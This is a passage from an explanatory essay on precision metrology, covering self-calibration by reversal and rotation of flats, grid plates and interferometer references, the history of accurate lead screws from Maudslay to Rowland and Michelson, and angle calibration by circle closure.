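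Reversal does not calibrate the sensor either. If the sensor reads 2 per cent high, the measured errors of both the ball and the spindle will be 2 per cent too large. This matters little when the errors are small, and even less to a machinist who adjusts a part until the readings agree. According to Hale, Evans and colleagues call this method a null test and distinguish it from true reversal.

### Turning the object alone

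Sometimes the engineer can turn the object but cannot easily move the sensor to the other side. Hale gives the example of a lathe cutting a flat face on a disc. As the spindle turns, it moves slightly in and out along its axis, in the same pattern on every revolution, and the tool cuts that pattern into the disc. If the machinist then replaces the tool with an indicator and turns the disc again, the spindle repeats the motion and the indicator's reading stays constant, so the disc appears perfect on the machine that cut it.

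Turning the disc relative to the spindle helps separate their errors. The machinist measures the disc in N equally spaced positions and averages the N readings at each spindle angle. The spindle's error is the same in every reading, so it stays in the average. The disc's error moves round by 1/N of a turn each time. If that error is a wave with n crests per turn, the readings sample it at evenly spaced points of its cycle and it averages to zero, unless n is a multiple of N. In that case each step moves one crest onto another, and the wave stays in the average at full height.

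The procedure therefore separates the disc's errors from the spindle's, except for waves whose number of crests per turn is a multiple of N. With twelve positions, it cannot separate waves with 12, 24 or 36 crests, for example. These waves do not show if the same spindle cut the disc, because they cancel the spindle's motion. If the disc was made elsewhere, they do show, but the engineer cannot tell how much comes from the disc and how much from the spindle.

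Combining two sets of positions saves work. Three positions leave multiples of 3 and four leave multiples of 4, so together they leave only multiples of 12, as twelve positions would. Cui and colleagues mention a combined scheme by Haitjema that replaced the usual twelve steps with seven and achieved an uncertainty of 4 nanometres.

The same reasoning shows that a procedure cannot detect an error pattern that looks the same after every movement it uses. Suppose we add a pattern F to any machine's error and subtract F from the object's. In the original position the readings do not change, because the sensor responds only to the sum of the two errors. When the object moves, its −F moves with it, and the readings differ from those of the unaltered pair by the difference between F and the moved F. If every movement leaves F looking the same, that difference is always zero, and the altered pair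 gives the same readings as the original.

Donaldson's reversal does better because it also moves the sensor. Adding F to the spindle's error and subtracting it from the ball's leaves M₁ unchanged but changes M₂ by −2F, so only F = 0 fits both readings. Loose set-up, by contrast, hides more. If a change in the readings could equally come from the engineer putting the object back slightly tilted or off centre, it reveals nothing. The once-per-turn wave is lost because an off-centre ball produces the same wave.

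### Three optical flats

An optical flat is a disc of glass, usually with one face polished flat to a small fraction of a wavelength of light. Opticians compare two of them in a Fizeau interferometer, which holds the faces close together and shines light through one on to the other. The two reflections combine to form bright and dark fringes that show how the gap varies. Like the colour on a pair of surface plates, the fringes depend only on the sum of the two surfaces' errors, but they also give a number for every point in a camera image.

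With two flats the optician has the same problem as a machinist with two plates. Reversing one flat, as with a straightedge, does not solve it. Hale explains that the light would then have to pass through the body of that flat, which bends it by an unknown amount. Opticians therefore bring in a third flat and compare all three in pairs. Let A(x, y), B(x, y) and C(x, y) be the surfaces' heights. The flats face each other, so one of each pair has left and right exchanged, and the three maps are

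M_AB = A(x, y) + B(−x, y),
M_AC = A(x, y) + C(−x, y),
M_BC = B(x, y) + C(−x, y).

Any surface is the sum of an even part, which is the same on both sides of the vertical centre line, and an odd part, whose heights change sign from one side to the other. The optician averages each map with its own mirror image, which removes the odd parts and leaves three sums at every point. The optician then solves these sums in the same way as for the centres of three surface plates. The odd parts are zero on the centre line, so the solution gives the complete profile there.

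The odd parts appear only as the differences A − B, A − C and B − C, so an odd shape that all three flats share stays hidden, like the twist in three Whitworth plates. To find it, the optician has to rotate one flat relative to another.

Ai and Wyant (1993), in *Absolute testing of flats by using even and odd functions*, did this with six measurements. Three were the ordinary pairings, and the other three paired flat B with flat A turned by 180, 90 and 45 degrees. Subtracting one of these last three maps from the original map of A and B removes B, because B has not moved, and leaves the difference between A in its original position and A turned.

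A second split divides each surface into parts that are even or odd from top to bottom, which gives four parts in all (even-even, even-odd, odd-even and odd-odd). A half-turn reverses the sign of the even-odd and odd-even parts and leaves the other two unchanged, so subtracting the measurements taken before and after the turn reveals the two that changed. The three pairings already give the even-even part. Only the odd-odd part remains unknown, and its simplest example is the saddle xy.

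Along any circle round the centre, the odd-odd part is a sum of sine waves, each with an even number of crests (2, 4, 6, 8 and so on). As with surface plates, a quarter-turn reveals the wave with two crests but not the one with four, which needs a 45-degree turn. Each halving of the angle reveals every other remaining wave.

| Turn | Crests in the waves it recovers | Crests in the waves still hidden |
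|---|---|---|
| 90° | 2, 6, 10, 14, … | 4, 8, 12, 16, … |
| 45° | 4, 12, 20, 28, … | 8, 16, 24, 32, … |
| 22.5° | 8, 24, 40, 56, … | 16, 32, 48, 64, … |

Polished glass usually has little error in the remaining finer waves. Ai and Wyant used simulations to test the limits of their six measurements. The method reproduced the simulated flats exactly, apart from rounding, when they were built from the first 36 Zernike polynomials, a standard set of smooth shapes for describing optical surfaces. They then added a bump one wavelength high near the edge of one flat, at the angle where the method performs worst. The reconstruction contained a false ripple with eight crests, about a tenth of a wavelength from peak to valley.

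Ai and Wyant tested the method on three real glass flats and concluded that poor reproducibility limited accuracy more than the missing waves did. The flattest of the three varied by about 0.03 of a wavelength, and at that level noise hid any clear features. The three calculated surfaces did not closely predict the six original maps, because the room had changed during the long series of measurements and handling had slightly changed the shapes of the flats. Ai and Wyant suggested that an iterative calculation could use the redundancy in the six measurements to reduce the resulting error. Adding finer turns would lengthen the series and give the flats more time to change.

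*Pixel Based Absolute Topography Test for Three Flats* (Parks, Shao and Evans, 1998) simplified the arithmetic by using mostly left-right and top-bottom flips of the image, which a computer can do very quickly. The paper demonstrated the method on surfaces 150 mm across that were flat to better than 25 nanometres. The flatness tolerance for the best grade of granite plate, at twice that width, is more than forty times larger. The calculation can be simpler still if it uses only the split into left-right even and odd parts, with turns needed only to find the odd part.

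The idea extends to curved mirrors. Wyant's lecture slides, *Absolute Testing*, describe a procedure that measures a spherical mirror three times: in its normal position, after a half-turn, and with its surface at the focus of the beam. At the focus, the light meets the mirror at practically a single point, so the mirror's shape has no effect and that measurement shows only the instrument's errors. In Wyant's example, a mirror that seemed to vary by 0.121 of a wavelength turned out to vary by 0.081.

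Opticians can also use a still pool of liquid as the reference instead of polishing one. Gravity levels the surface, which then follows the curve of the Earth. At a distance r from the centre, the surface falls below a true plane by r²/2R, where R is the Earth's radius. This is 1.8 nanometres at the edge of a pool 300 mm across and 0.4 nanometres at the edge of one 150 mm across, and the optician can calculate and subtract it. Vibration and dust disturb the surface. The liquid also climbs the walls of the vessel, so the pool must be wider than the flat. The glass must hang horizontally above the pool, where it sags under its own weight.

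### A grid plate with unknown marks

Makers of computer chips need to position patterns accurately in two directions. They mount the silicon wafer, or the mask that carries the pattern, on a moving table called a stage, and track its position with laser interferometers, which bounce beams off long mirrors on the stage. If the mirrors are slightly curved, or not quite at right angles, the recorded positions form a distorted grid. Makers could normally correct this by measuring a plate whose marks are in known places, but nobody can make such a plate more accurately than the best stages can measure it.

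The alternative is a rigid plate with a grid of marks whose positions are known only roughly. *Self-Calibration of Two-Dimensional Precision Metrology Systems* (Hu and Zhu, 2016) describes the standard procedure. The operator measures every mark with the plate in its original position, again after a quarter-turn, and again with the plate shifted one grid step from its original position.

Let G(m, n) be the stage's error at column m and row n, and A(m, n) the error in the position of the mark that starts there. The first measurement of that mark gives G(m, n) + A(m, n). After the shift, the same mark is at column m + 1, and measuring it gives G(m + 1, n) + A(m, n). Subtracting the first measurement from the second removes the mark's error and leaves the change in the stage's error from one column to the next. If the mark appears 0.30 micrometres out of place before the shift and 0.45 after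 it, the stage's error is 0.15 micrometres greater at the second column. The operator never sets the plate down exactly as intended, so the calculation must also find the plate's small offset and rotation in each position.

Shifting the plate cannot by itself reveal a uniform error in the stage's scale. If the x scale is too long by one part in 100,000 and the marks are 10 mm apart, the error adds 0.1 micrometres at every step, just as if the operator had shifted the plate 0.1 micrometres too far. Giving the plate a quarter-turn moves the row of marks from x to y, which reveals any difference between the two scales. If both scales are too long by the same proportion, no turn or shift reveals the error, and the operator needs an outside length standard.

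Turning the plate about a single point also misses some errors. If the stage's errors push all four corners of the grid outwards equally, the pattern looks the same after every quarter-turn about the centre, so the turns can't reveal it. M. R. Raugh, who worked on machines that draw circuit patterns with electron beams, made this argument in the 1980s. *Methods, apparatus and computer program products for self-calibrating two-dimensional metrology stages*, a patent that builds on his work, gives his conditions for a complete calibration. The operator needs at least three views of the plate, with turns about two different points or a turn and a shift. A hidden error would then have to look the same when turned about both points. Such a pattern repeats across the whole stage, and the points must be chosen so that no real distortion can repeat in that way.

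With a grid of marks, a shift of one step is enough. Together, the quarter-turn and this shift miss only an equal displacement of every mark, which is just a different choice of starting point, and an even stretch of the whole grid, which is the error of scale. A shift of three steps could also miss errors that repeat every three marks. Neither the turn nor the shift measures the stage's errors between marks, so engineers estimate those from the values at neighbouring marks.

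According to Hu and Zhu, Raugh's calculation was laborious and could become unstable when the readings were noisy. M. T. Takac and colleagues replaced it with direct comparisons from mark to mark, which were simpler but very sensitive to noise. J. Ye then used Fourier analysis, which breaks the distortion into waves, and kept the final error to about the size of the random noise. Hu and Zhu kept the three positions but solved for all the errors at once by least squares, choosing the values that fit all the readings best. For a grid of 11 by 11 marks, their main method has 468 equations for 242 unknowns.

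They tested the method by simulation. The stage's errors had a standard deviation of 0.46 micrometres and the plate's about 0.5. With no noise, the method recovered the stage's errors exactly, apart from rounding. With random noise of 0.05 micrometres in the readings, the remaining error was 0.033 micrometres, about a fifteenth of the plate's error. Reducing the noise by a factor of a hundred reduced the remaining error by about the same factor.

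These figures show that the plate's inaccuracy does not limit the accuracy of the result. However, the simulated plate was perfectly rigid, and the noise was independent from reading to reading. If a real plate bent differently each time the operator set it down, A would change, and averaging more readings in each position would not remove the resulting error.

### A shifted flat and the bowl it cannot show

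Engineers still find new uses for these techniques. *Two shear-shift absolute test of reference error for white-light interferometers* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) deals with measuring X-ray mirrors whose surfaces must be accurate to better than 2 nanometres from peak to valley. The instrument compares a small patch of the mirror with a reference surface inside its lens, so any error in the reference appears in every measurement.

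A common way to find the reference's error is to measure many patches of a good flat and average the maps. The patches' own errors tend to cancel, but the reference's error remains because all the maps share it. According to Wyant's slides, the patches must be further apart than the correlation length, the distance over which heights on the surface resemble one another. Otherwise neighbouring patches share errors, and some of the flat's shape remains in the average. Hu and colleagues point out that engineers usually do not know this distance and many laboratories do not have a good enough flat.

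They instead used an imperfect flat that varied by about 5 nanometres and measured it in five positions: its original position, two different shifts sideways and two different shifts up or down. A single shift of 10 pixels would hide any pattern that repeats every 10 pixels. A one-pixel shift would avoid this, but heights one pixel apart differ so little that noise swamps the difference. Two longer shifts solve the problem if their lengths in pixels have no common factor. For example, a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels and also every 11 must be the same at every pixel, as long as the field is wide enough for both shifts.

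Larger shifts made the calibration much more repeatable. Two calibrations a day apart differed by 0.76 nanometres from peak to valley when the shifts were about a fifth of the field's width, and by 6.5 nanometres when they were a fiftieth. Hu and colleagues also compared the better calibration with the averaging method, for which they used a much flatter surface. They give the largest disagreement as 0.23 nanometres in their results and 0.55 in their conclusion, both within their target of 1 nanometre.

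That agreement does not cover every shape, because their analysis leaves out the terms x², xy and y², which shifts cannot reveal. Moving the surface x² sideways by d changes it to x² + 2dx + d², and the extra terms describe only a tilt and a change of height. The operator levels the flat again after each move, so the tilt could equally come from the levelling.

Hu and colleagues say that shifts cannot resolve these terms without rotation, but rotation would recover only some of them. A quarter-turn reverses the sign of the saddles xy and x² − y², so it would reveal both. The bowl x² + y² looks the same after any turn, and shifting it adds only a tilt. To detect a bowl 1 nanometre deep across the instrument's 8.6 mm field, an engineer would have to know the tilt after each shift to about 0.2 microradians, fifty times finer than the inclinometers Lestrade describes. Without that precision,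 a hollow reference and a matching domed flat would pass the test at every turn and shift, just as two spherical plates do, and the engineer would need a third surface to separate their errors.

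## Making a screw more accurate than the lathe that cut it

The measuring machine whose errors NBS mapped in the 1970s moved on one of the most accurate lead screws in the world. A lead screw turns steady rotation into steady travel. Each turn pushes a nut, and whatever the nut carries, forward by the pitch, the distance from one thread to the next. A toolmaker cannot make a better screw simply by cutting it on a lathe, because the lathe copies the errors of its own lead screw into the new one.

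### How the errors pass on

In a screw-cutting lathe, a metal bar turns while a rotating lead screw moves a cutting tool along it. Gears link the bar's rotation to the lead screw's. Equal gears give the new thread the same pitch as the lead screw, and other gears, called change wheels, give other pitches. In 1853, Scientific American's *Machinery and Tools as they are* described every screw made this way as "either a reduced or enlarged copy" of the lead screw's merits and defects.

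Suppose that after n turns the lead screw has moved the tool a distance

x(n) = pn + E(n),

where p is the intended pitch and E(n) the error. If the tool is 20 micrometres too far along after 100 mm of travel, the new thread is 20 micrometres out of place at that point, whatever gears the machinist has fitted. Play in the gears and bending of the bar add further errors, so a series of copies tends to get worse, like the links in a calibration chain.

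The error has three main parts:

E(n) = sn + r(n) + a sin 2πn.

The first error is a wrong total pitch, where every turn is too long or too short by the same amount s. The second, r(n), is the error of run, a drift in the pitch along the length of the screw. The third is periodic error, which pushes the nut ahead and holds it back by an amount a within each turn, and machinists call a thread with this fault "drunk".

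None of these errors matters much in a bolt. In a lead screw or a measuring screw, all three turn into errors of position.

### Maudslay's first screws

Someone had to make the first good screws without a good lead screw. Holtzapffel's *On Originating Screws* describes how Anthony Robinson, a workman at the Soho works in Birmingham, made a screw seven feet long and six inches thick. He wrapped paper round a metal cylinder, marked the paper with sloping lines, pricked the lines through to the metal, and cut a rough thread with file and chisel. He then cast a nut of lead and tin around this thread and used the nut to guide the cutters that finished the screw. The nut bore on many hand-cut threads at once, so an error in one would have moved it only slightly.

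Henry Maudslay tried several methods and preferred an inclined knife. He hollowed the blade to fit a smooth cylinder and set it at a slight angle. As the cylinder turned, the cut drew the knife along and left a spiral groove. On a cylinder of diameter d, a knife at angle α gives a pitch of πd tan α. For 20 threads to the inch on a one-inch bar, α is about 0.9 degrees, and an error of a hundredth of a degree changes the pitch by about 1 per cent. But the error is the same all along the bar, so the thread can be even although its pitch is wrong. Holtzapffel reports that Maudslay made some hundreds of screws this way and that many agreed remarkably well, which is evidence that the method was repeatable but little evidence that the pitch was right.

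John Cantrell's essay in Cantrell and Cookson supports the main points of this account. Cantrell dates Maudslay's surviving knife machine to about 1800 and says a second tool deepened the groove. Maudslay cut these first screws in soft metal, then used a satisfactory one as the master in a lathe to cut others in harder metal. Roe's older history, on Today in Science History, adds that Maudslay used the knife to make the lead screws for his first screw-cutting lathe. Both accounts date that lathe to about 1797, so if Roe is right, Maudslay was using the knife before he built the surviving machine.

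Maudslay then tried to even out the errors in his lead screws. Holtzapffel reports in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws* that Maudslay used different parts of a lead screw in turn and reversed it end for end. He also geared two lead screws together and joined their nuts with a bar. The middle of the bar, which drove the tool, moved by the average of the two nuts' movements. If the screws had errors E₁ and E₂, the tool's error was (E₁ + E₂)/2, which is smaller than the larger error and may be smaller than both.

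Averaging could not remove every error. If two identical screws have a pitch that grows steadily from one end to the other, reversing one cancels the error. Each screw is then too coarse where the other is too fine by the same amount, so the middle of the bar moves evenly. But if both screws are coarse at the ends and fine in the middle, reversing one changes nothing, and the tool copies the full error. Averaging also fails to correct a pitch that is too long throughout.

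### Removing a known error

By these means Maudslay made a brass screw about seven feet long. He compared it with a standard measure and found that it differed from its nominal length by less than a sixteenth of an inch (1.6 mm). Holtzapffel treats the error as one part in a thousand for the sake of explanation, though he thought it was nearer one in two thousand. To correct an error of one part in a thousand with change wheels, Maudslay would have needed wheels with 1,000 and 999 teeth.

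Instead Maudslay gave the tool a small extra movement. The tool sat on an upper slide, which could shift slightly on a lower slide that the lead screw drove. A bent lever, with one arm ten times as long as the other, connected the upper slide to a straight bar beside the lathe. The lever added no movement when the bar lay parallel to the tool's path. If he set the bar at an angle, so that it moved the long arm sideways by one inch over the cut, the short arm shifted the tool by a tenth of an inch. To remove an error of a sixteenth of an inch, he would have had to slope the bar by five-eighths of an inch over the cut.

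The lever also reduced the bar's own faults tenfold, so a bump of a hundredth of an inch moved the tool by only a thousandth. Because the bar was straight, it spread the correction evenly and could correct only the total pitch. A suitably curved bar, or a cam that turns with the screw, can also correct the error of run or the periodic error, but only if its maker already knows the error at every point.

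Those errors were hard to find. Maudslay's friend Barton was also working on screws, but he moved the tool with a chain or flexible band. Each man made a 15-inch screw with the same pitch. When they laid the screws side by side, the threads agreed along their whole length, and they considered both screws perfect. In 1810 they gave them to Edward Troughton, a maker of astronomical instruments. He used two microscopes with cross-wires like a pair of compasses, to compare spans of 20, 50 or 100 threads at different places along each screw. The screws turned out to be "full of all kinds of errors". The pitch varied from place to place, and some of the threads were drunk.

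The agreement between Maudslay and Barton was weaker evidence than it seemed. They had used different methods, but they had judged the agreement with the naked eye, which would miss small differences, so each man's errors could have been independent of the other's. Troughton's method was finer and needed no accurate ruler. The microscopes only had to stay the same distance apart while he moved from one part of the screw to another. If 50 threads filled the gap between them at one end of the screw and overran it at the other, the pitch was uneven. An even screw with the wrong pitch would have passed this test, which is why Maudslay also needed the standard measure.

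Troughton's results sent both men back to work, and Holtzapffel says they eventually succeeded. Cantrell considers Maudslay's most impressive screw to be one that was five feet long and two inches thick, with 50 threads to the inch and a foot-long nut containing 600 threads. Maudslay made it for dividing the scales of astronomical instruments, and it won a government award of £1,000.

A nut of that length averages the errors of the threads it touches. If all 600 threads had independent errors of equal size, the nut's position would be about 24 times more accurate than a single thread's. Real errors of run extend over many neighbouring threads, so the gain is smaller, and averaging does not correct an error in the total pitch.

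### Rowland's grinding nut

Seventy years later, Henry Rowland, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, used a long nut to remove the errors from the screw itself. He wanted to make diffraction gratings, which are mirrors with thousands of fine parallel grooves that spread light into its colours. A ruling engine cuts the grooves one at a time with a diamond, and between strokes its screw turns slightly to move the mirror forward. If the screw doesn't move the mirror the same distance each time, the grooves are unevenly spaced.

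In 1882, Rowland announced in *Preliminary notice of the results accomplished in the manufacture and theory* that he had a "practically perfect" screw, in which he had found no error as large as 1/100,000 inch (0.25 micrometres). He credited a new process rather than luck, and described it in Encyclopædia Britannica's *Screw*. He wrote that it was not difficult to cut a screw up to a yard long with errors no greater than 1/1000 inch. William Rogers of Harvard did this by moving the lathe tool to counteract the errors of the lathe's own screw. Rowland thought the highest accuracy required grinding the screw.

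Rowland wanted a finished screw 9 inches long and 1⅛ inches thick, so he cut about 12 inches of thread on a bar of soft steel, at about 20 threads to the inch. He then made a nut about 11 inches long in four segments, with collars that drew them together around the screw. He put the screw in a lathe, surrounded it with water kept at a constant temperature to within 1 degree Celsius, and ran the nut back and forth with emery and oil, tightening it as the metal wore away. Every ten minutes he turned the nut end for end. He continued grinding for two weeks, which would mean about 2,000 reversals if he never stopped.

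The nut travelled nearly 20 inches at first and about 10 by the end, when Rowland used finer emery and ran the lathe more slowly to avoid heating. He either counterweighted the nut or kept the screw upright throughout, so that the nut's weight would not wear the ends too thin. If the threads became blunt, he recut the nut with a short tap, at least five days before the finish. Finally, he cut off the ends of the screw, where the grinding was imperfect.

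The process depends on the fact that a long, stiff, tight nut can fit every part of a screw only if the pitch is uniform. Let E(s) be the error of the screw's thread at a distance s along it, and N(s) the error of the nut's thread. When the nut has moved a distance d, it fits if

E(s + d) = N(s) + c(d)

at every point along the nut, where c(d) is a small shift of the whole nut. If the nut is to move freely, this must hold for every d. Subtracting the equation for d = 0 gives

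E(s + d) − E(s) = c(d) − c(0).

The right-hand side does not depend on s, so any two stretches of thread of the same length must have the same error. Apart from a choice of starting point, the error must therefore be E(s) = ks, which grows evenly along the screw. The error of run is gone, and so is the periodic error, because d includes fractions of a turn as well as whole turns.

The nut binds while the pitch is uneven, pressing hardest where a thread is out of line, so the emery removes the most metal there. The nut wears too, but each part of it passes over many parts of the screw, so a bump on one does not stay opposite a matching hollow on the other. Reversing the nut end for end keeps any difference between its ends from wearing a lasting pattern into the screw.

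The nut has to be long because a slow drift in pitch causes little misfit over a few threads, and the misfit grows in proportion to the length in contact. Length also prevents the nut from wobbling. A short nut can follow a drunken thread by tilting back and forth as the screw turns. If Rowland's 11-inch nut tilted like this, its ends would have to swing sideways about ten times as far as the thread was out of place, and the screw would stop them. The nut must also be stiff, because a flexible one could bend to follow the errors.

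The error that survives, ks, is a wrong total pitch. A nut and screw that both have a pitch 1 per cent too long will run together perfectly, just as two plates with matching spherical curves will slide over each other. Grinding therefore cannot correct the average pitch, which stays roughly as the lathe cut it. Rowland's first engine cut 14,438 lines to the inch when the screw turned by one division of its head, an awkward number that probably nobody chose. This did little harm to a grating, because spacing that is even but slightly wrong only slightly changes the angle at which each colour leaves. Anyone using the screw to mark out inches would have to compare it with a standard.

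The nut and screw also had to keep the same relative length. Brass expands more than steel when it warms, so over 11 inches a temperature change of 1 degree alters the difference in their lengths by about 8/100,000 inch. Rowland allowed brass for the nut but recommended steel.

### Mounting the screw

A ground screw can still move a carriage unevenly if its bearings are poor. Rowland thought the mounting was harder to perfect than the screw, and worked from the principle that "no workmanship is perfect; the design must make up for its imperfections". No maker can get a screw to turn exactly about its own centre line, or set it exactly parallel to the slides that carry the mirror. Because of these errors, a nut bolted to the carriage drags it sideways with each turn. Rowland therefore let the carriage rest only on its slides and had the nut push it from behind.

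He made this nut in two halves and held them against the screw with springs. Each half pushed on one side of a ring, and the ring could swivel where it joined the carriage. If one half moved slightly ahead of the other, the ring swivelled and the carriage moved by the average of their movements. Maudslay had used a bar between two nuts to do the same for his lathe tool.

Long steel strips rested against a guiding edge and stopped the halves of the nut from turning with the screw. Rowland could shape this edge to correct small errors of run, because a slight rotation of the nut also moves it along the thread. If a strip touches the edge 10 inches from the screw's axis and the screw has 20 threads to the inch, a bump of 1/100 inch in the edge moves the nut by only about 8 millionths of an inch. An ordinary filed edge could therefore make corrections far finer than its own accuracy. Rowland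 could also move the edge back and forth once per turn to cancel periodic error.

He expected a good machine of this kind, at a constant temperature, to make a 6-inch scale with no error greater than 1/100,000 inch. Gratings needed even smaller periodic errors. In one of his own engines, the head that measured the screw's rotation was slightly off centre or unevenly divided. This shifted the grooves by 1/300,000 inch (85 nanometres) in a repeating pattern, which ruined every grating he made without correcting it.

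So small an error matters because it repeats. A regular error acts like a second, much coarser grating laid over the first, and produces false lines called ghosts on either side of each true line in the spectrum. If the grooves are a distance d apart and move back and forth by a, the nearest ghosts have a brightness of about

(πma/d)²

relative to the true line. Here m is the order of the spectrum, since a grating produces several spectra side by side. With 14,438 grooves to the inch, an error of 1/300,000 inch gives ghosts about 2 per cent as bright as the true line in the first order and 9 or 10 per cent in the second. Even a millionth of an inch gives 0.2 per cent in the first order, so a spectroscopist could mistake a ghost for a faint line from another element.

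Rowland blamed the mounting for the ghosts, but Harrison wrote in *The Challenge of the Ruled Grating* (1950) that the screws themselves still had rather serious periodic errors after Rowland's grinding. Later experience is closer to Rowland's view. In *Diffraction gratings at the Mount Wilson Observatory* (1986), Babcock traced such errors to the bearing at the end of the screw or to other parts of the spacing mechanism, and reported that large gratings from his laboratory's second engine showed no errors from the screw itself.

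### A grating cut in half

Rowland had a simple way to measure the engine's periodic error without an equally accurate instrument. He ruled a short grating with very long lines on thin glass and cut it in two. He laid one half over the other with their ruled faces together and moved one sideways by half the pitch of the screw. When he held them to the light, the two sets of lines together formed broad dark bands. The bands were straight if the engine had no periodic error and wavy if it had one.

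Moving one half by half a pitch places each groove over one that the engine ruled half a turn earlier or later. If the error at one point in the turn is a sin θ, half a turn later it is a sin(θ + π), which equals −a sin θ. The difference is

a sin θ − (−a sin θ) = 2a sin θ,

so the test doubles the error, like the reversals of the previous section. The bands also magnify it. When one groove shifts by a full groove spacing relative to the other half, the pattern shifts by a full band, and the bands can be far enough apart to see with the naked eye. For Rowland's error of 1/300,000 inch, the waves would depart from a straight line by about a tenth of the distance between bands. He measured that proportion to find the size of the error, set his correcting device to match, and then found by trial where in the turn the correction should start.

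Errors that repeat an even number of times per turn leave the bands straight and so stay hidden, as they do when a disc is measured in only two positions, half a turn apart. A shift of a quarter of the pitch would reveal the error that repeats twice per turn.

### Bringing in light

Albert Michelson at the University of Chicago wanted gratings about twice as wide as Rowland's, and began building an engine with a screw more than 20 inches long. He objected to endless grinding because it rounds off the threads. In *The Ruling and Performance of a Ten Inch Diffraction Grating* (1915), Michelson explained that he tried to make the errors small but above all constant, so that a mechanism could correct them. For the same reason, the NBS group chose a machine that repeated well.

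Michelson measured the remaining errors with an interferometer. A standard made of two mirrors a fixed distance apart sat beside the carriage. He moved the carriage by the length of this standard, used interference fringes to measure how far off it was, advanced the standard and repeated the step. The mirrors were 0.1 mm apart for finding periodic error and 10 mm or more for error of run. The procedure resembles Troughton's test with two microscopes, but a whole fringe corresponds to about 1/100,000 inch and Michelson could read a tenth of a fringe. He corrected periodic error through the gear that turned the screw, and error of run through the nut.

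Michelson's best evidence was a photograph made with a grating 9.4 inches wide. A grating's resolving power is the wavelength of light divided by the smallest difference in wavelength that the grating can separate. Michelson reported a resolving power of 600,000 from the original negative, against a theoretical 660,000. Other makers later disputed the figure, but nobody could check it because he had dropped the grating. According to Harrison, it fell out of its box while Michelson was speaking at a banquet for his Nobel prize. Babcock heard from one of Michelson's students only that Michelson had dropped it on a concrete floor.

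Babcock also explains that the engine never performed as well as Michelson had hoped because the periodic errors from the end bearing soon changed, and the cams could correct only for the errors he had measured. Screws can change in storage, too. Harrison describes a 20-inch screw from Chicago that was originally correct to within seven millionths of an inch along its whole length. During the Second World War it lay supported only at its ends and sagged by about 1/10,000 inch, which gave it a periodic error some forty times too large for ruling gratings.

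At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Harrison's group took over Michelson's engine and used an interferometer to monitor the carriage continuously. One electrical signal followed the interference fringes as the carriage moved, and another followed the rotation of the screw. When the two signals differed by as little as a fiftieth of a wave, a motor brought them back into agreement. Harrison kept the screw because it was steady over short distances and times, while the fringes were more precise but sometimes disappeared.

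This arrangement no longer depended on the errors staying constant. The wavelength of mercury light also provided an absolute standard of length, which grinding could not. Because that wavelength set the spacing of the grooves, a screw with slightly the wrong pitch could still put them in the right places.

In 1959, Babcock's laboratory at Mount Wilson, the Carnegie Institution's observatory in California, added a simpler control system to its own engine. Each groove spacing equalled a small whole number of fringes, so the system did not need to count them. It detected when a fringe had stopped off centre, by as little as a few thousandths of its width, and corrected the position during the next step. MKS's *Ruled Diffraction Gratings* describes a commercial engine that has a similar system and has been producing gratings since 1953. Its makers still lap the lead screw as accurately as they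 can, and the interferometer corrects the errors that remain in the threads and bearings.

Even measurements made with light needed correction, because light's wavelength in air depends on the air's density. A 1 per cent fall in atmospheric pressure lengthens the wavelength by nearly three parts in a million. Across a 10-inch grating, this produces an error of 27 millionths of an inch, but the last groove should be within about one millionth of its proper place. The Mount Wilson engine therefore tilted a glass plate in the light beam to compensate for changes in air pressure.

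## Dividing a circle when the total is known

If a craftsman cuts 360 equal spaces round a wheel, each is exactly one degree, because together they make one full turn. If the spaces are unequal, some are too large and others too small, and their errors add up to zero. A screw has no such known total, so its thread can be perfectly even and still have the wrong pitch, and the craftsman needs an outside standard of length to detect the error.

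Metrologists use the term closure for an exact total, known in advance, that a set of measurements must add up to. For a circle, geometry fixes the total at exactly 360 degrees. Closure can help with lengths too, but someone has to measure the total first. Hale gives the example of a step gauge, a bar with steps at regular intervals. An engineer can compare the steps with one another and then use the length of the whole bar to find the size of each, but any error in that length passes to the steps.

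### Four right angles and one unknown angle

Suppose an engineer wants to measure the four corner angles of a square block with polished sides. *Uncertainty Analysis for Angle Calibrations Using Circle Closure* (Estler, 1998) analyses a method in which the engineer points two autocollimators at neighbouring faces of the block. Each autocollimator measures small changes in the direction a face points. The angle between the two instruments stays fixed at about 90 degrees, but nobody knows its exact value. The engineer turns the block to bring each corner in front of the instruments and reads how much larger or smaller the corner's angle is than the fixed angle.

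The readings are +3, −1, +2 and 0 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, or about 5 micrometres at a distance of one metre. Let x be the fixed angle's departure from 90 degrees, and a₁ to a₄ the departures of the four corners. Then

a₁ − x = 3, a₂ − x = −1, a₃ − x = 2, a₄ − x = 0.

These four equations have five unknowns. If all five angles were an arcsecond larger, the readings would be the same. But the four corners must total 360 degrees, so their errors sum to zero. Adding the equations gives −4x = 4, so x = −1 and the fixed angle is 90 degrees minus 1 arcsecond. Adding x to each reading gives corner errors of +2, −2, +1 and −1 arcseconds.

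An error that is the same in every reading does not affect these four results. If the instruments always read 5 arcseconds too high, x comes out as −6 and the corners are unchanged. Sag in surface plates was also the same in every comparison, but it left all three plates domed. Estler points out that an error of scale remains. If the autocollimators read every angle 2 per cent too large, the calculated errors will also be 2 per cent too large, which for this block is at most 0.04 arcseconds.

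A mistake in a single reading is more serious. If the engineer writes down 6 instead of 2 for the third corner, the calculation gives errors of +1, −3, +4 and −2. They still add up to zero because the calculation forces them to. The engineer has already used closure to find x, so has nothing left to check the readings with.

### From hand division to Ramsden's engine

Eighteenth-century sailors found their latitude by measuring the angle of the sun or a star above the horizon with an octant or a sextant. An error of one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, put their calculated position off by about a nautical mile. The scales on these instruments therefore had to be evenly divided, and craftsmen did this by hand.

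John Bird of London, one of the best dividers, relied on halving because a craftsman can find the middle of a space by striking equal arcs from both ends, while dividing by three or five takes repeated trials. But repeatedly halving a 90-degree quadrant never produces a single 5-minute space, because the quadrant contains 1,080 of them and the fourth halving leaves 67½. In the method he published in 1767, Bird therefore laid off an arc of 85 degrees 20 minutes, which contains 1,024 such spaces, and halved it ten times. He set out the first arc from calculated lengths on a straight scale, so an error in that scale could enter the angles. Because a quadrant is only a quarter of a circle, he could not detect the error by checking that the angles totaled 360 degrees.

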